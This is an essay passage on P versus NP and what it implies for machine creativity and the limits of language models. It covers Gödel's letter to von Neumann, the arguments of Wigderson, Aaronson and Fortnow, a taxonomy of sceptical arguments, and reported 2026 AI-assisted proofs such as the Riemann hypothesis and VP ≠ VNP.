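Some specific predictions of this kind have already failed. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that GPT-2, an early language model, could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained only on text would be able to. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums later that year. Performance has since scaled well beyond simple situations. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the leading AI companies' code, and in November systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP.

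In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable. One would expect this if most practical problems have structure that a program can learn and ciphers lack it by design. This fits Guerzhoy's distinction between structured and arbitrary sources.

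These successes don't formally refute the theorem, because AI-by-Learning is about matching human behaviour, which a system doesn't do when it proves something no person could. Engineers can also train such a system with a program that checks its proofs, which provides information that no sample of human behaviour contains. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out human-level systems that use other sources of information, although van Rooij and colleagues say it rules out both human-like and human-level systems.

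Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument about the resources that training requires. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a standard measure of language models' prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation used in training. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. This growth is polynomial, so the task counts as tractable, but it can still become too expensive. Van Rooij and colleagues also mention that developers may run out of good training data. Limits like these could stop progress well short of human-level AI even if NP-hardness is not an obstacle.

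Their prediction is hard to test as it stands, because they treat apparent success as a sign of poor testing. It would be easier to assess if they named in advance a test that every decoy should fail. Such a test could measure how closely a model's behaviour matches people's as situations get longer and more complicated. If the match fell to chance and further training didn't help, that would support the prediction.

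### A taxonomy of sceptical arguments

The Ingenia theorem is one of many arguments that language models face some basic limit. Guerzhoy sorted the best-known ones by the kind of limit they involve. One dates from 1843, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that stitch together likely sequences of words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that human-level language requires an internal model of the world, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that intelligence requires reasoning about the effects of actions.

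| Kind of limit | Claim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputability | No algorithm can produce human-level language | Lovelace; Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Intractability | An algorithm exists, but every one takes too long | Fodor's frame problem, as a conjecture |
| Learnability | A fast algorithm exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem; LeCun; Pearl |
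| Capacity | Language models can't represent the algorithm | "Stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Human-level language is not a computation at all | Bender and Koller's claim that text alone can't teach meaning |

Many arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to claim something stronger. Guerzhoy interprets the statement that language models have no model of the world as a claim about what they can learn, because a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Some arguments fit several categories, and he finds three of them in a 2023 newspaper article by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors.

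The proven arguments concern much simpler systems. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied perceptrons, networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A unit in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. For the unit to stay off when both inputs are off, t must be at least zero. For it to turn on for either input alone, both weights must exceed t. But then their sum also exceeds t, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. A network with one more layer can solve the problem.

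A similar argument applies to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. They can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits that matter may lie too far back. This limit is less serious for large language models, which take in far more context and process it through many layers.

Guerzhoy concludes that even the sceptical arguments about language models that can be stated precisely are "far from admitting proof", usually because cognitive science has not described human abilities exactly enough and because hardness results concern the worst case. He credits van Rooij and colleagues for stating their argument formally, which allowed him to find the gap in it. He expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

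## P versus NP as a picture of insight and creativity

The Ingenia theorem concerns a defined task, but many people use P versus NP more loosely, as a picture of discovery. In an afternoon, a student can follow a proof that took its author years to find, and a listener who loves a symphony usually could not have written it. Yates, in *On the Mathematical Problem of Human Creativity*, compares the question to a jigsaw puzzle of a clear blue sky, which is very slow to assemble but easy to check once complete.

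If P ≠ NP, some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. That would not necessarily explain why nobody has reduced creativity to a method, or mean that machines can never be creative. Gödel, Wigderson and Aaronson all made versions of the comparison between P versus NP and creativity, but none of them drew that conclusion about machines.

### Gödel's letter

In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), Gödel asked von Neumann, who had cancer and died the following year, how much computation it takes to find proofs. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Von Neumann had raised a similar question in 1949 about a procedure for deciding statements of elementary algebra and geometry.

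If the time needed to find a proof of length n grew only as fast as n or n², a mathematician could choose a very large n and let a machine look for a proof of that length. If it found none, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Gödel thought this prospect "entirely possible", though later writers tend to treat it as too good to be true.

His first reason was that he could show only that the number of steps grows at least in proportion to n. His second was that mathematicians had already found reductions of the required size, from N steps to log N or its square. For a proof of 1,000 binary symbols, N is 2^1000, about 10^301, while log N is 1,000 and its square is a million.

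His example of such a saving was finding out whether any square number leaves a given remainder when divided by a given prime. For instance, some square does leave remainder 2 when divided by 7, because 3² = 9. Trying squares one at a time would take far too long for a prime of 100 digits, but a theorem called the law of quadratic reciprocity reduces the work to a few hundred divisions. Gödel also wondered how hard it is to tell whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time method, so a large saving was possible there too. Most specialists now think no such saving is possible for proofs.

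### Where the comparison is exact

Gödel's question fits the definition of NP. An instance consists of a statement in a fixed formal system and a limit of n symbols on the length of its proof. A program can check a proposed proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. This takes polynomial time, provided that n counts towards the size of the input, for example as a row of n strokes. If n were written in digits, a limit of a billion would add only ten symbols to the input, but reading a proof of that length would take a billion steps.

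The problem is also NP-complete for standard systems, as Aaronson notes. One way to show this is to translate 3-SAT into it. Each formula becomes the statement "some assignment of true and false satisfies this formula". If such an assignment exists, the statement has a short proof, consisting of the assignment and a check of each clause. If none exists, the system can refute the statement by checking every assignment, so a consistent system can't also prove it. A fast way to tell which statements have short proofs would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

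It would also produce the proofs themselves. A program could test whether some proof within the limit begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then the second, and so on until one does, and then repeat the process for the next position. With 30 symbols, finding a proof of 1,000 symbols takes at most 30,000 tests. The program could even find the shortest proof by lowering the limit until no proof fits. So if a practical algorithm showed that P equals NP, anyone with a program for checking proofs could also find them.

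But the definition covers only part of what mathematicians do. The problem takes the statement and the formal system as given, and Gödel explicitly excluded formulating axioms from the work a machine could take over. The problem also leaves out deciding which definitions to introduce or which conjectures are worth proving.

### Wigderson's argument from recognition

Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, extends the comparison from proofs to discovery in general. He first claims that people expect to recognise solutions quickly to many of the questions they seriously study. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 200 pages long and took mathematicians a couple of years to check. Wigderson estimates that a fully formal version might fill 20,000 pages, which a computer could check in a second.

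Wigderson's main example from science is the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in Geneva. It produces billions of collisions a second, far too many to store, and fewer than one in a million provide new information. Its designers therefore had to write programs that decide immediately which data to keep. Wigderson regards these programs as an efficient way of recognising new knowledge, and as evidence that scientists can make their standards explicit when they have to.

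If a fast program can check whether a discovery meets people's standards, the search for such a discovery is in NP. Packing suitcases into the boot of a car is NP-complete, so a fast method for packing could also be used to find proofs, engineering designs and scientific theories that pass such a check. Wigderson says that most people expect P and NP to differ because they cannot believe a mindless robot could produce Wiles's proof and Einstein's relativity in quick succession.

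His argument thus infers P ≠ NP from creativity, the reverse of the popular version. He calls it speculative and gives more weight to the decades that thousands of people have spent looking for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems. This caution is sensible, because a fast algorithm need not resemble discovery at all. On Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an example from Gasarch of a test for whether a group of mutual friends exists. The test calculates numbers from a table of who knows whom, and the answer is yes if two particular numbers differ by enough. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every test of this sort, including those that involve no searching and nothing like insight.

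The collider also shows a limit of explicit standards. Its programs keep only the kinds of event that physicists specified, so they may discard a phenomenon nobody thought of. A program can look for the shortest theory that fits the data, as in the theorems about explaining behaviour, but scientists also have to judge whether the theory explains anything.

### Mozart and the problem of taste

Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* lists ten arguments for P ≠ NP. The ninth is that if P equalled NP, creative leaps would have no special value. "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", he writes, and everyone who could follow a proof would be Gauss. He adds that, if P equalled NP, we would expect living things to have already evolved to exploit this.

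Aaronson qualified the argument when readers questioned it. One asked whether finding a group of mutual friends in a network takes as much creativity as composing. He answered that it takes as much as any task whose results a computer can check quickly, such as proving theorems or finding compact theories, but conceded that Mozart was "a tougher sell". Another reader suggested that his list of arguments would also fit a world in which P equals NP but the algorithms are too slow to use. Aaronson agreed about four of them, including the ninth.

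Mozart is a harder case because nobody has a fixed procedure for checking symphonies. Wigderson speculates that a listener's pleasure comes from a highly individual but efficient evaluation. That may be true of a single hearing, but evaluations change. In 1913 part of the audience jeered at the first performance of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which orchestras now play regularly. Creativity also requires novelty. An exact copy of a Mozart symphony sounds as good as the original, so a test for creative work would have to take account of everything people have already written.

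Suppose, however, that a scientist could hold one listener's taste constant and describe it as a logical circuit that accepts or rejects any score. Deciding whether the listener would accept some piece of at most n notes would then be in NP, and for arbitrary circuits it would be NP-complete. But arbitrary circuits include listeners such as one who accepts only scores that encode the prime factors of an enormous number. Real audiences may be far easier to please, and the hardness result does not establish how hard it is to write music for them.

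Aaronson's remark also depends on people being able to describe their musical taste exactly. Even if P equalled NP, a program would need such a description before it could compose to a music lover's taste, and people can enjoy a symphony without being able to give one.

### The same limit for people

In *Opinion 76*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2006) attacked an earlier version of Wigderson's argument, given in a lecture in Madrid. He objected to the suggestion that a simple mechanical device could not have the creativity that great proofs require. He thought human creativity was a collection of heuristics supplied by nature, and predicted that automated creativity would very soon surpass it. He added that P would still differ from NP.

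*Zeilberger on why P differs from NP*, a 2006 post on the blog *in theory*, accepts that algorithms will eventually do better than people but argues that Zeilberger misunderstood the point. The post takes the point to be that creating something good requires much more effort than appreciating it, for people and algorithms alike. This version is more defensible. Wigderson's 2009 essay also draws no line between people and machines, since it treats the brain as an efficient computing device.

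In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls the belief that P ≠ NP would stop computers from ever replacing mathematicians a very common misunderstanding. P ≠ NP suggests only that machines that overtake people will, like people, lack a general-purpose method for mathematical discovery. Using P ≠ NP to set people apart from machines would require evidence that people can efficiently solve arbitrary instances of NP-complete problems, and the experiments with puzzles provide none. If the brain isn't a computer at all, P ≠ NP may not limit it, but then the difference between people and machines comes from that assumption.

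Aaronson also asks how people manage to do mathematics if finding proofs is so hard in general. Part of his answer is that evolution and mathematical culture have given them useful heuristics. He thinks it is probably more important that mathematicians mostly ask questions that arise within some explanatory framework, because such questions tend to have answers within reach. Fermat's Last Theorem looked arbitrary until the 1980s, when mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves, and within about a decade Wiles had proved it. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. When Aaronson wrote, the conjecture had almost no such connections and remained unproved.

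### Particular proofs and a universal method

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method that works on every instance, but it would allow any amount of success on particular instances. Wigderson distinguishes the "universal" creativity that P = NP would bring from the "sporadic" creativity of people who make discoveries. He also admits that mathematicians usually face single questions, while P and NP classify families of questions. Zeilberger made this a main objection, arguing that each famous open problem is a single statement and that introducing a parameter n can be misleading.

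Wigderson wrote in 2009 that no computer one could buy would solve the travelling salesman problem even for 100 cities, although a computer had found the shortest tour of 2,392 cities more than twenty years earlier. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow says that software now often solves practical instances of NP-complete problems, or comes close. He therefore treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

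Mathematics in 2026 provides much more striking examples. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, came three days after Alpöge's announcement.

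Neither discovery required P = NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof has 17.4 million lines. If each line had 40 characters from an alphabet of 30, the number of possible texts of that length would have about a billion digits. The system must have exploited some structure in the problem that let it ignore almost all of them, but it did not need a method that would do the same for every statement with a proof of that length.

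AI systems have also supplied ideas people would ordinarily call creative. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network, settling a question that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas entirely, with minimal human intellectual intervention. They then checked and simplified the work.

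These systems still fail often. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, but Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that its system solved under 10% of the problems it received. We would expect this from Wigderson's sporadic creativity, but it is not much evidence for P ≠ NP. Some of the unsolved problems may have no proof of manageable length, and even a universal method would have failed on those.

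The Riemann proof also shows that checking a proof is different from appreciating it, although the comparison treats them as one. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Computers have verified the proof, but nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis is true. The definition of NP requires only the mechanical check, not the understanding of a student who follows a proof and sees why it works.

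### Fortnow's "Optiland"

When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, Fortnow and his colleagues joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million, since it could be used to solve the other six. He recalls the joke in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), after an AI system had produced a computer-checked proof for one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis, also one of the six, followed two weeks later, while P versus NP remained open.

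Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has the benefits of P = NP but where secret codes still work. He argued in 2022 that computing was heading there, though machine learning still struggled with arithmetic and he could only hope for an AI system that would fill in the details of his proofs. In June 2026 he wrote that AI and other advances had brought the world to Optiland, and by November he was asking what P = NP would still make possible besides breaking codes.

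Gödel's letter suggests one answer. A fast universal method could establish that a statement has no proof of a given length, whereas an AI system that finds no proof leaves the question open. The method could also find the shortest formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may be far shorter than 17.4 million lines. Both would help mathematicians, but only if the method were fast enough to use.

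Fortnow also believes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The proof of VP ≠ VNP offers some evidence for and against this view. He explains on Computational Complexity that the proof relies partly on diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. But it avoids nearly all the algebraic geometry that specialists had developed for this kind of problem, so the AI system found a route they had missed. Aaronson is more optimistic about AI. He was especially impressed by an OpenAI proof that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, because he had never expected a lower limit above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

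He also doubts that codes will stay safe. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI companies held unpublished results about breaking codes, though he was much less sure what those results were. Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that one major result would soon appear and would not endanger any system in use. He took rumours of more dangerous results seriously but had no specific information about them. If the rumours are true, Fortnow's Optiland may not last.

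Breaking today's codes would not show that P equals NP. Many codes rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Aaronson points to strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete. A fast method for factoring could therefore expose bank transfers and private messages without providing a general method for finding proofs.
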